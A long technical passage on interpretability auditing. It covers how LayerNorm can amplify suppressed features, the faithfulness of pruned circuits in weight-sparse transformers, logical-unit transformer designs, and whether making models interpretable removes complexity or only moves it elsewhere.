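Elhage and colleagues originally added the extra LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. That may still be part of why it helps, since SoLU makes most values very small, and a network can learn poorly from tiny inputs even if it has no spread features to recover.

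They now think at least part of the improvement came from superposition passing through LayerNorm as small activations. The recovery in performance fits this account, but they call it circumstantial evidence. The left/right test is more direct, but it shows only that unrelated activations become relatively larger, not that they improve the model's predictions.

### Weak signals in pruned circuits

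LayerNorm can also make an extracted circuit look more complete than it is. This has happened in small language models with mostly zero weights, after researchers pruned them to the few components needed for one task. Pruning shortens the vector that reaches the model's last LayerNorm, which then divides it by a smaller number.

Suppose 30 components each add 0.1 to the score of the right word, for a total of 3, and the standard deviation at the last LayerNorm is 10. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, so their contribution becomes 0.3. A circuit with only three of these components adds 0.3 before LayerNorm. If removing everything else lowers the standard deviation to 1, the contribution after LayerNorm is still 0.3, and the three components seem to contribute as much as all 30.

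Freezing the scale prevents this. The auditor runs the intact model on each input, saves every number that LayerNorm divides by, and reuses those numbers when running the circuit. In the example, the three components then contribute 0.3/10, or 0.03. When a researcher applied this test to pruned sparse models in February 2026, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Freezing the scale does not guarantee a faithful circuit. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and pruning used only sentences in which the names had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model usually succeeded. Freezing the scale reduced this problem in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one, possibly because of the pruning settings.

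### Language models without LayerNorm

Removing LayerNorm from a trained model would permanently prevent normalization from restoring suppressed features. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) did this for the smallest version of GPT-2, an older language model, with 500 million tokens of further training. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

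The method replaces the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each input with a constant, its average over many inputs, which makes the step linear. Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model, so the method replaces them one at a time, training briefly after each replacement until the loss settles. An additional loss term penalizes differences in the standard deviation between positions in the text.

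The table gives the loss on a filtered collection of texts. The middle column shows the loss for a control model, which received the same amount of further training but kept LayerNorm.

| GPT-2 version | Original | Further training, with LayerNorm | Further training, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
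| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

For the two larger models, removing LayerNorm raised the loss by less than 0.02 compared with the control. Longer training did not close the gap, which suggests that LayerNorm gives a small but lasting benefit.

The filter had excluded texts containing tokens that did not appear in the further-training data. On the unfiltered collection, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original model. The median losses were much closer, at 1.09 and 1.01. A very small number of texts caused almost all of the difference in the averages. An auditor who tests a normalization step only on ordinary text could therefore miss inputs for which it is essential.

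The models without LayerNorm also show how neurons can affect the output by changing LayerNorm's scale. The last layer of GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but directly affect the scores of all words about equally. They make the vector longer, which increases the standard deviation LayerNorm divides by and brings the scores closer together. If two words have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets 88% of their combined probability. Doubling the standard deviation changes the scores to 2 and 1, and the first word's share falls to 73%.

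Baroni and colleagues found that fixing each of the three strongest confidence neurons at its average value raised the original model's loss but did not change the loss of the model without LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. They think the inactive confidence neurons only partly explain this.

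Direct logit attribution, a common method for measuring a component's effect, would miss this role because it holds the scale fixed. It divides the component's output by the scale recorded in the intact model, then calculates how much the result adds to a word's score. To measure the exact direct effect, one subtracts the component's output, recomputes the scale and takes the change in the score. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the two measurements differed by an average of 49% of the typical effect, but they were identical without LayerNorm.

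Attribution patching, a faster way to estimate the effect of replacing internal values, was no more accurate without LayerNorm. Other nonlinear steps probably cause its errors, so removing normalization makes some measurements exact but leaves much of the network as hard to analyse as before. The altered models also differ internally from the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the vector for the first token is usually several times longer than the others, but this difference disappears when LayerNorm is removed. Findings about a model without LayerNorm may therefore not apply to the original.

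GPT-2's LayerNorms come before the attention layers, the blocks of neurons and the final output. The extra LayerNorm in SoLU models is in a different place, so these results don't show that it is dispensable. But the same procedure could help decide between the two explanations for SoLU's recovery. If the extra LayerNorm only makes training easier, a finished SoLU model should perform almost as well when researchers gradually replace the scale with a constant. A large and lasting drop in performance would suggest that the model needs the amplification. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because further training could enlarge the next layer's weights and amplify the weak activations there.

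### How much superposition is there to hide?

The concern about SoLU assumes that ordinary networks depend on superposition, so that suppressing it must either reduce performance or let it return elsewhere. Several studies from 2026 question that assumption.

Much of the disagreement is about how to judge whether a neuron is interpretable. The SoLU raters examined only the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron contributes "John" to the output in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John the Evangelist. The SoLU raters'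 standard could count this neuron as uninterpretable, so the figure of 35% for ordinary models may be too low.

Their finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once suggests that fewer features are hidden in ordinary neurons than Elhage and colleagues feared. A feature could still be spread thinly over many neurons. In the eight-neuron example, each of the four active neurons contributes to only one concept, but none reveals it alone. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still read the fact from them together, though not from a single neuron.

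In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, and researchers had turned to them largely because neurons seemed unreadable. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

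If strong activations account for most of what ordinary models compute, reading them is less misleading than the experience with SoLU suggests. However, Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations only from the neurons of selected "experts", blocks that the model switches on for particular tokens, and left a permanently active block untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that 7.8% of the active neurons remained in the selected experts alone, but about 18% remained when that block is included.

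Weak activations may also differ between designs. Cammarata says that counting them mostly adds related meanings, as when a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. But the left/right neuron's weak activations were often unrelated to its main meaning. Both observations could be right, because SoLU, unlike ordinary training, rewards a network for keeping strong activations clean. The 2026 findings come from models without SoLU, so they are not evidence of what SoLU's extra LayerNorm restores.

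They do make the other explanation for SoLU's recovery more plausible, that the LayerNorm helped mainly by correcting the scale. If ordinary neurons contain little superposition, suppressing it should not have hurt performance as much as making the model 30 to 50% smaller.

Superposition could also be concentrated in the residual stream rather than the neurons. The residual stream is the running list of numbers to which each attention layer and block of neurons adds its output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition there, arguing that the need for compression is much greater in the stream and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Most transformers apply LayerNorm or a close variant to this stream, so even a model with clean neurons could have normalization steps that rescale overlapping features.

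The strength of an activation may carry meaning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that makes a language model perform a different task when added at each of four lengths. This shows that a weak value can have a different effect on a model from a strong one, not just a smaller effect, but Hewitt optimised the vector for this purpose, so neurons may not behave this way.

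### Testing a normalization step

An audit of readable neurons followed by LayerNorm should sample examples from the full range of activations, including near-zero and negative values. The auditor draws one set based on activations before LayerNorm and another based on activations after it. Raters then judge whether each example fits the neuron's description, without knowing which set it came from or how strong the activation was. If poor matches are much more common after LayerNorm, as with the left/right neuron, LayerNorm is probably amplifying something that the description leaves out.

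The auditor can then remove activations below a cut-off and measure the loss twice, once with LayerNorm's scale recomputed and once with the scale saved from the intact model on the same input.

| Loss with recomputed scale | Loss with saved scale | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The removed activations matter little on this text |
| Hardly changes | Rises | LayerNorm amplifies the remaining values and makes up for the removal |
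| Rises | Hardly changes | The removal does its damage by changing the scale |
| Rises | Rises | Later layers need the removed activations |

Several cut-offs are better than one, since the answer may depend on where "weak" begins.

The saved scale differs between inputs, so dividing by it still amplifies inputs on which every neuron is weak. To test that amplification, the auditor leaves all the activations in place and divides by the same constant for every input. In the eight-neuron example, the standard deviations after SoLU are 0.09 for the spread feature and 1.17 for the single-neuron feature. Dividing both vectors by the average, 0.63, gives lengths of 0.41 and 5.25 instead of 2.83 for both, so the spread feature stays small.

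A sudden change of scale can damage any model, so this test needs a control, such as a model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. The auditor changes one layer at a time in both models and compares the rise in loss. The most informative inputs are those with the smallest original standard deviation, because LayerNorm amplified their values most. If the SoLU model does much worse than the control specifically on those inputs, it was probably relying on features that SoLU had made too small to notice in the activations.

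## Sparse weights and logical units in language models

SoLU changes how neurons activate, but each neuron still has a weight for every possible input and output, so even when a neuron has a clear meaning, it is hard to trace what makes it activate. Two newer designs for language models constrain the computation more directly. One sets almost all the weights to zero, and the other makes each unit compute a simple logical operation such as "A and not B".

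### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can exchange information with only a few channels (individual numbers) of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many channels.

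They then extracted a circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Pruning gives every node an on/off switch and trains the switches, with the model's weights fixed, to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes switched on)

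Mean ablation turns a node off by fixing it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer varies with the input. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

At any given loss, circuits from a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model that predicted code equally well. A circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges was enough to choose the correct closing quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

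Gao and colleagues tested whether each circuit was sufficient and necessary for its task. The model could still do the task when they fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value, but its performance collapsed when they fixed only the circuit's nodes in the same way.

They also used one circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit for closing nested brackets averages a bracket detector over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the ablation tests, because the full model had not been pruned, so pruning could not have caused its failure.

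The bracket circuit also shows that a small circuit can depend on exact values, as soft concept scores do. One of its nodes takes different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so a reader who knows only whether the node is active cannot work out the answer.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The design also includes a dense table with a score for every pair of adjacent tokens, so the sparse weights don't have to store how often one token follows another. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about four million entries, which are individually easy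 to read but form a large dense part of a model described as sparse.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid sparse training by starting from a finished dense model. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB, so that each intermediate unit reads from a few numbers and writes to a few others. They applied this to single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Compared with methods that train a replacement for part of the network, their method needed less than 1% of the data and usually gave circuits with fewer edges.

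These units belong to an approximation of the original model, so an auditor also has to measure what the approximation loses. The errors can accumulate when the method replaces many matrices at once. Yan and colleagues retrained the nonzero values after replacing all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small.

### Circuits that pruning can create

In February 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the sparse-training experiments with models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, but on the third only some of them did, and the difference was smaller. The researcher then tested the circuits and found several ways in which they failed to describe the models they came from.

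One test used a nonsense version of a pronoun prediction task. In the real task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home" and predicts "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, it must predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy. On the real task, a circuit of about 10 nodes reached a similar loss.

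Pruning can find a circuit for a nonsense task because the choice of which nodes to keep carries information. In a model with 10,000 nodes, choosing 30 can carry up to 291 bits, while assigning one of two words to each of the task's ten names takes only 10. The search can therefore assemble behaviour from parts that serve other purposes in the full model. However, the nonsense circuit needed three times as many nodes, so circuit size is still some evidence of whether a behaviour was already there. An auditor can use a nonsense task as a control and distrust any circuit that is not clearly smaller than the one found for that task.

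Another pruned circuit left out an attention pattern found in the full model, where one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit contained none of the nodes that produce this pattern, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the whole phrase was enough to convey the gender. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the model does not need to find the name, although the full model does find it.

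Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned circuit and the full model. One node was negative for female names in the pruned circuit but positive for male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but its value at the end of a sentence did not distinguish them in the full model. In both cases, labelling the node from its activity in the pruned circuit would give it the wrong name.

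The last test used the "him" or "her" task from the experiment with frozen LayerNorm scales. Because the two names in the pruning prompts always differed in gender, a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender instead of matching the first name's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on prompts with two names of the same gender, compared with 89% on prompts with names of different genders.

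The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. The circuits that failed on same-gender prompts often gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, as the reversal rule would. A low loss on the pruning data therefore did not guarantee that a circuit followed the model's rule, and two runs with the same settings could produce circuits with opposite behaviour.

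Not all of these failures apply directly to the original circuits. The researcher set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for pronoun matching would then have needed about 100 nodes. The researcher concluded that the results show a problem with the pruning method and are little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising.

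### Random and adversarial ablations

Standard pruning tests a circuit only with every node outside it turned off. Suppose three nodes add 2, 3 and −3 to the score of the right word. A circuit that keeps only the first node produces the same total as the full model, so the other two seem irrelevant. But removing only the second changes the total to −1, and removing only the third changes it to 5. The second and third nodes cancel on this input, but they may matter separately on others.

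The proposed remedy is to remove different combinations of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, chosen at random or by an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. If the circuit is complete, its answer should stay the same whichever combination is removed. This also makes it harder for a circuit to exploit LayerNorm's rescaling, because the circuit has to work at many scales.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applies this principle to a language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original, and a learned function estimates which pieces matter for each input. During training, an adversary removes the other pieces, wholly or partly, in whatever combination changes the output most. Training penalises that change, so pieces count as unnecessary only if the output barely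 changes under the worst combination the adversary finds.

Passing the adversarial test does not prove completeness, because fifty optional pieces have about 10¹⁵ on/off combinations and an adversary can test very few of them. An adversary that chooses a different combination for each input may also break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so it is better to use one combination for a whole batch. When Yan and colleagues applied the method's original version to single matrices, the result did not match the model closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits.

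Sparse circuits would probably do worse under stricter tests. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues replaced irrelevant nodes with values from other text instead of averages, and found this test much harder for circuits to pass. The 16-fold figure comes from pruning without a stricter test of faithfulness. The researcher who ran the replication proposed building a better test into the pruning and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

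### Fewer weights, but as many nodes

The apparent size of a circuit also depends on whether one counts edges or nodes. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image classifiers after training, retrained the models to recover accuracy, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions, and Zhang compared circuits that did so equally well. Zhang never let LayerNorm divide by less than it did in the full model, so that it would not amplify the remaining nodes.

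The circuits had about 3 times fewer weights after 70% pruning and 9 times fewer after 90%. However, removing those proportions of weights evenly across the model would reduce the count by factors of 3.3 and 10, so the circuits did not become simpler relative to the rest of the model. In the versions retrained on labels, the circuits contained 15.8% of the nodes at both levels of pruning, compared with 15.0% in the dense model. There are 74,160 nodes in total, so a person would have to interpret more than 11,000 of them with or without pruning.

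Zhang also tested whether the dense circuits contained the weights each class depended on. After pruning 70% of the weights without retraining, Zhang restored the pruned weights in a class's own circuit. This reversed 93% of the total loss in the classes' log probability for one pruning method and 81% for another. Restoring as many weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. Accuracy on the American alligator class fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% after its circuit was restored. The circuits are therefore meaningful, and their failure to shrink is probably not just a defect in how they were extracted.

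The study does not contradict the results on sparse training. Zhang suggests that training under a sparsity limit can organise the computation around that limit, whereas later pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. The choice between counting edges and counting nodes probably does not fully explain the difference, because the February 2026 replication also counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks. But a count of weights alone cannot show that a person has less to understand.

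### Explaining single weights

An auditor can avoid the problems of pruning by changing one weight in an otherwise intact model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A large language model then proposed short rules for those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied:

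recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on where the rule applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

They also calculated the recovery with the weight on only where the rule does not apply. Suppose removing a weight entirely raises the loss by 0.0010. If the loss rises by only 0.0002 when the weight is on just where the rule applies, the recovery is 0.8. If it rises by 0.0009 when the weight is on just where the rule does not apply, the recovery is 0.1. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75 in the first case and at most 0.25 in the second, and the rule applies to at most half of the text.

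The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rules reliably passed on ten new samples of text. The story models come from the replication.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The gap between the two story models does not depend on pruning, and it is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to explain. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had reliable rules, but most nonzero weights had none. Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes or why. Some rules are just lists of tokens, which predict where a weight matters but give a reader little idea of its function.

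### Units built from logical operations

Oskin's transformers take the other approach and limit what each unit can compute. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026), a unit computes two values between 0 and 1 from the input x, then combines them:

A = σ(a · x), B = σ(b · x)

"A and B" = A × B

"A and not B" = A × (1 − B)

If the operands A and B are 0.9 and 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. A person can read the operation directly but still has to find out what the operands detect.

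*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) extends this to attention. An attention head normally copies a list of unrestricted values from the positions it attends to. In this design, each value passes through a sigmoid, either alone or as part of one of the logical operations. The bounds apply to what a head detects, while the weights that determine what it writes to the residual stream are unrestricted.

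Oskin had first tried the reverse, tying each head's output to the vocabulary so that a person could read it as a list of words. But in training, the heads learned to lower the loss in an easier way, by writing the same constant for every input to raise the scores of common words. They stopped detecting anything, so their outputs were readable but carried no information about the text.

With free outputs, 44% to 62% of the bounded channels in five attention designs were selective. A channel is selective if more than half of its values are within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance is at least 0.003. Some channels in the middle layers responded to recognisable groups of words, such as "body, mind, love" or "businesses, taxes". The table compares an ordinary model with 12 versions that have logical units in both attention and feed-forward layers.

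| Test | Ordinary model | Models with logical units |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 25.4% | 24.5–26.6% |
| BLiMP: choosing the grammatical sentence | 80.7% | 79.8–81.6% |
| ARC-Easy: simple science questions | 41.2% | 37.4–39.9% |

Oskin describes this as parity. The first two tests support that, but all 12 versions did worse than the ordinary model on the third. An unusually good run of the ordinary model could explain this, because each model was trained with only one random seed. After further training, the ordinary model was slightly ahead on LAMBADA and BLiMP. The results therefore rule out a large loss of quality at 125 million parameters, the only size tested, but not a modest one, and they may not hold for larger models.

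### What remains unread

The definition of "selective" is lenient for logical operations. If both operands are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which counts as decisively off even though neither operand is decisive. This may explain why 60% to 62% of channels in the logical attention designs were selective although only about a third of operand values were near 0 or 1. A penalty on intermediate operand values made more operands decisive, but the share of selective channels fell to between 44% and 56%.

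Many operands also have several meanings. About half of the selective channels that Oskin examined had a clear meaning. In one model, the unit that promoted superlatives such as "most" and "best" computed "A and not B" from two operands that both detected determiners, words like "the". The operation is readable but doesn't explain the result, and Oskin doesn't know why it works. Oskin named the unit after the words its output promoted, which required interpreting the free output weights after training.

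Attention in the early layers is even harder to read. In the combined models, 64% to 69% of attention channels counted as constant because their variance was below 0.003, and most of these were in the early layers. Oskin thinks the feed-forward layers take over the simple local work. But a channel that alternates between 0.01 and 0.05 has a variance of only 0.0004, and an output weight of 25 would turn that difference into a full unit. Free output weights could therefore amplify variation below the variance threshold, much as LayerNorm can amplify small activations. To check, an auditor can fix the supposedly constant channels at their average values and measure the loss.

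The combined models also depend on ordinary units, which make up half or three quarters of each feed-forward layer. When Oskin replaced all of them with logical units, training failed within about 16,000 steps.

Training also failed for a model with nine bounded and three unbounded attention heads per layer. In two layers, the average output of the unbounded heads had reached sizes of 441 and 523, compared with about 3 for the bounded ones. Oskin concludes that the three heads had to represent everything the other nine could not. This would be a direct case of displaced complexity, but the measurements come from a single point after the failure had begun, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. Models with six or twelve bounded heads trained normally.

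*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) tries to fix several of these problems. The penalty on intermediate values, v(1 − v), is zero both for a unit that switches between 0 and 1 and for one that is always 0. Training could therefore minimize this penalty by producing dead units, and in one model only 2% of feed-forward operands were selective. Adding a penalty on low variance raised this to 25%, and letting each unit learn its own mixture of a logical operation and an ordinary activation raised it to 78%.

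The 78% is weaker evidence than it appears, because training optimised the same variance threshold that defines a selective operand. Many operands ended up only just above the threshold, and the percentage could change by tens of points between stages of training. Most of the logical units also contained some of the ordinary computation that had previously been in separate units, since only about 20% of the units had a mixture that was more than 90% logical.

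Oskin also measured how many directions were needed to restore the effect of each layer's "A and B" units on the loss, by removing their combined output and putting back a simplified version. In the first layer, four directions restored 95% of the effect, while near the end of the network it took about 256. In the eleventh of the twelve layers, the direction with the most variation restored only 3.7% of the effect, so an auditor who starts with the strongest activity there would miss almost all of the computation that affects the prediction.

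## Deciding whether complexity was removed or moved

Most of the designs so far made one part of a network easier to read while harder computation continued elsewhere. A simple argument suggests that this must always happen, because complexity is conserved:

1. The task requires a certain amount of computation.
2. The interpretable model performs as well as an ordinary network.
3. The readable part does less of that computation than before.

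Simplifying one part of a network doesn't prove that another part must do more, but the other parts are often a good place for an auditor to look.

### Testing the conservation argument

A task requires some minimum amount of computation, but an ordinary network may do far more. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The networks got every possible sum right, using a block of 512 neurons with about 131,000 weights. A one-line program gives the same answers. Replacing the network with that program would remove complexity without moving it anywhere.

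The theorems that seem to show that complexity is conserved apply to exact copies of a model. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest equivalent program and proves that any much simpler explanation must differ from the model on some inputs. But a designer usually needs only similar accuracy, and two classifiers that are both 90% accurate can disagree on up to a fifth of all inputs. The inputs on which a simpler model differs may also never occur in practice.

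Some functions have no short description. By Rao's counting argument, at most 2¹⁰¹ − 1 functions have a program of 100 bits or fewer. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label those combinations "yes" or "no", so almost all of these labelings need a longer program. But real tasks are not random labelings, and how far a given task can be simplified is an empirical question.

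The premise of equal performance is often false. SoLU reduced performance until an extra LayerNorm restored it, and limiting an encoder to small image patches lowered its accuracy at classifying species. A design that lowers performance may actually have removed computation, along with some of the model's abilities.

Computation can also be absent from the finished model because it was done earlier. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that finding the best small decision tree is a hard computational problem. The search happens once, before anyone uses the tree, and none of it appears in the tree that people read.

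### Many equally accurate models

Rudin argues that for many problems a simple model can match a complicated one. The argument starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that a dataset often permits many different models with about the same error, and called this the Rashomon effect. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as the models f in a class F whose training error L̂ is within a margin θ of the best model's:

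{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(best model) + θ }

If this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. The proof also requires that simple functions can closely approximate the complicated ones in the set.

Noise enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. A problem is noisy in Rudin's sense if the same input can have different labels, as when two patients with identical records have different outcomes. Noise makes complicated models generalise worse, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler classes, in which a larger share of the models belong to the set. Noise also makes models harder to rank. If it limits accuracy to 70%, a score measured on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points at 99% accuracy.

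Semenova and colleagues examined 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In all 52, a larger class of models at first reduced the training error, but beyond some point the error hardly changed and the share of good models in the class fell. This is good evidence that extra depth or a higher degree soon stops helping on such data, but it does not show that a deep image network has a simple equivalent.

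Rudin's team predicted manhole fires in New York from repair tickets typed by dispatchers and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid. The engineers could read the logistic model, and their comments helped the team find problems in the data and improve the predictions.

Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems, mostly with tabular data, and describes computer vision and language as non-noisy fields in which very complex networks dominate. Noise explains only part of this. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites handwritten digits as a non-noisy dataset on which almost any method does well. Predicting the next word is noisy by Rudin's definition, since most sentences can continue in several ways, yet larger language models keep doing better, as the four sizes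 of GPT-2 did. For language, the condition that simple functions can approximate complicated ones probably fails.

In a concept bottleneck model, the reply may therefore apply to the final layer but not to the encoder. Predicting a patient's outcome from twelve clinical variables is a noisy problem with tabular data, so a simple final layer may lose no accuracy. Recognising those variables in an x-ray is a vision problem, and the encoder that does it can be as complicated as ever.

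*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes running several different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, as an easy check before searching for a simple model. Similar accuracy across them suggests a large Rashomon set, which makes the search more promising.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero (2026) claims that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. He reports that a model can meet formal conditions for interpretability and still be able to express any function. But a model with input-dependent weights can also express any function, because its weights are computed by a network that no one interprets. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a design removed complexity or moved it.

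### Why information measures fall short

The leakage measures in earlier sections use mutual information, which cannot register an encoder's work. If t is any fixed calculation on an input X, then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A photograph therefore holds at least as much information about the species as any layer that processes it, so by this measure a hundred-layer encoder adds no information and may lose some.

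Suppose a designer gives a bird model 200 binary concepts, from "is species 1" to "is species 200". If the encoder is accurate, the concepts carry exactly the information their names describe, so leakage is zero. Rounding the scores changes nothing because they are already binary, and no path bypasses them. The final layer outputs the species whose concept is true. This model would pass every leakage test, although its encoder is an ordinary bird classifier.

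Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that does register this work. They first fix a family V of predictors that the observer can use, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best predictor in that family:

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f(y | x) over predictors f in V

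Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that X provides:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that ignore X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a limited V, computation can create usable information. An encrypted message holds as much mutual information about its subject as the decrypted text does, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it.

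For example, let x be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and let the label be whether x is odd. The predictors in V choose one cut-off and assign one probability to each side. An optimal cut-off separates 1 from the other three numbers. This leaves no uncertainty about the label when x is 1, and 0.918 bits otherwise, because a third of the other numbers are odd. The average uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so x provides 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits of usable information. If a layer first computes the remainder of x after division by 2, a single cut-off gives the label exactly. Usable information then rises to 1 bit, while mutual information stays at 1 bit.

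An auditor can measure the usable information at each part of a model by letting V be the simple rules a person could follow. In the "is species 17" model, such rules can extract almost no information about the species from the pixels but nearly all 7.6 bits from the encoder's output, so the encoder does nearly all of the classification.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures how much one set of values adds for a given family of predictors when another set is already known. An auditor could use it to measure how much information a side channel adds beyond the displayed scores. The amount depends on the family of predictors, so the auditor has to report which one they used.

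Usable information still measures the result of a computation, not its difficulty. The remainder step added 0.689 bits with one trivial operation, and a deep network might need millions of operations to add as much. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes measuring how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. This measure is mainly meant for choosing training data, so it doesn't measure the size of an encoder's computation either.

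### Describing the whole model

Counting everything a person would need to be told is a more direct test. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, divide the description length of an explained model into two costs:

total = representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to specify every component and how the components connect. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate the components to ideas the reader already has. If someone rewrites a model without changing what it computes, the new version is easier to explain only if

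bits saved on representation ≥ bits added to interpretation

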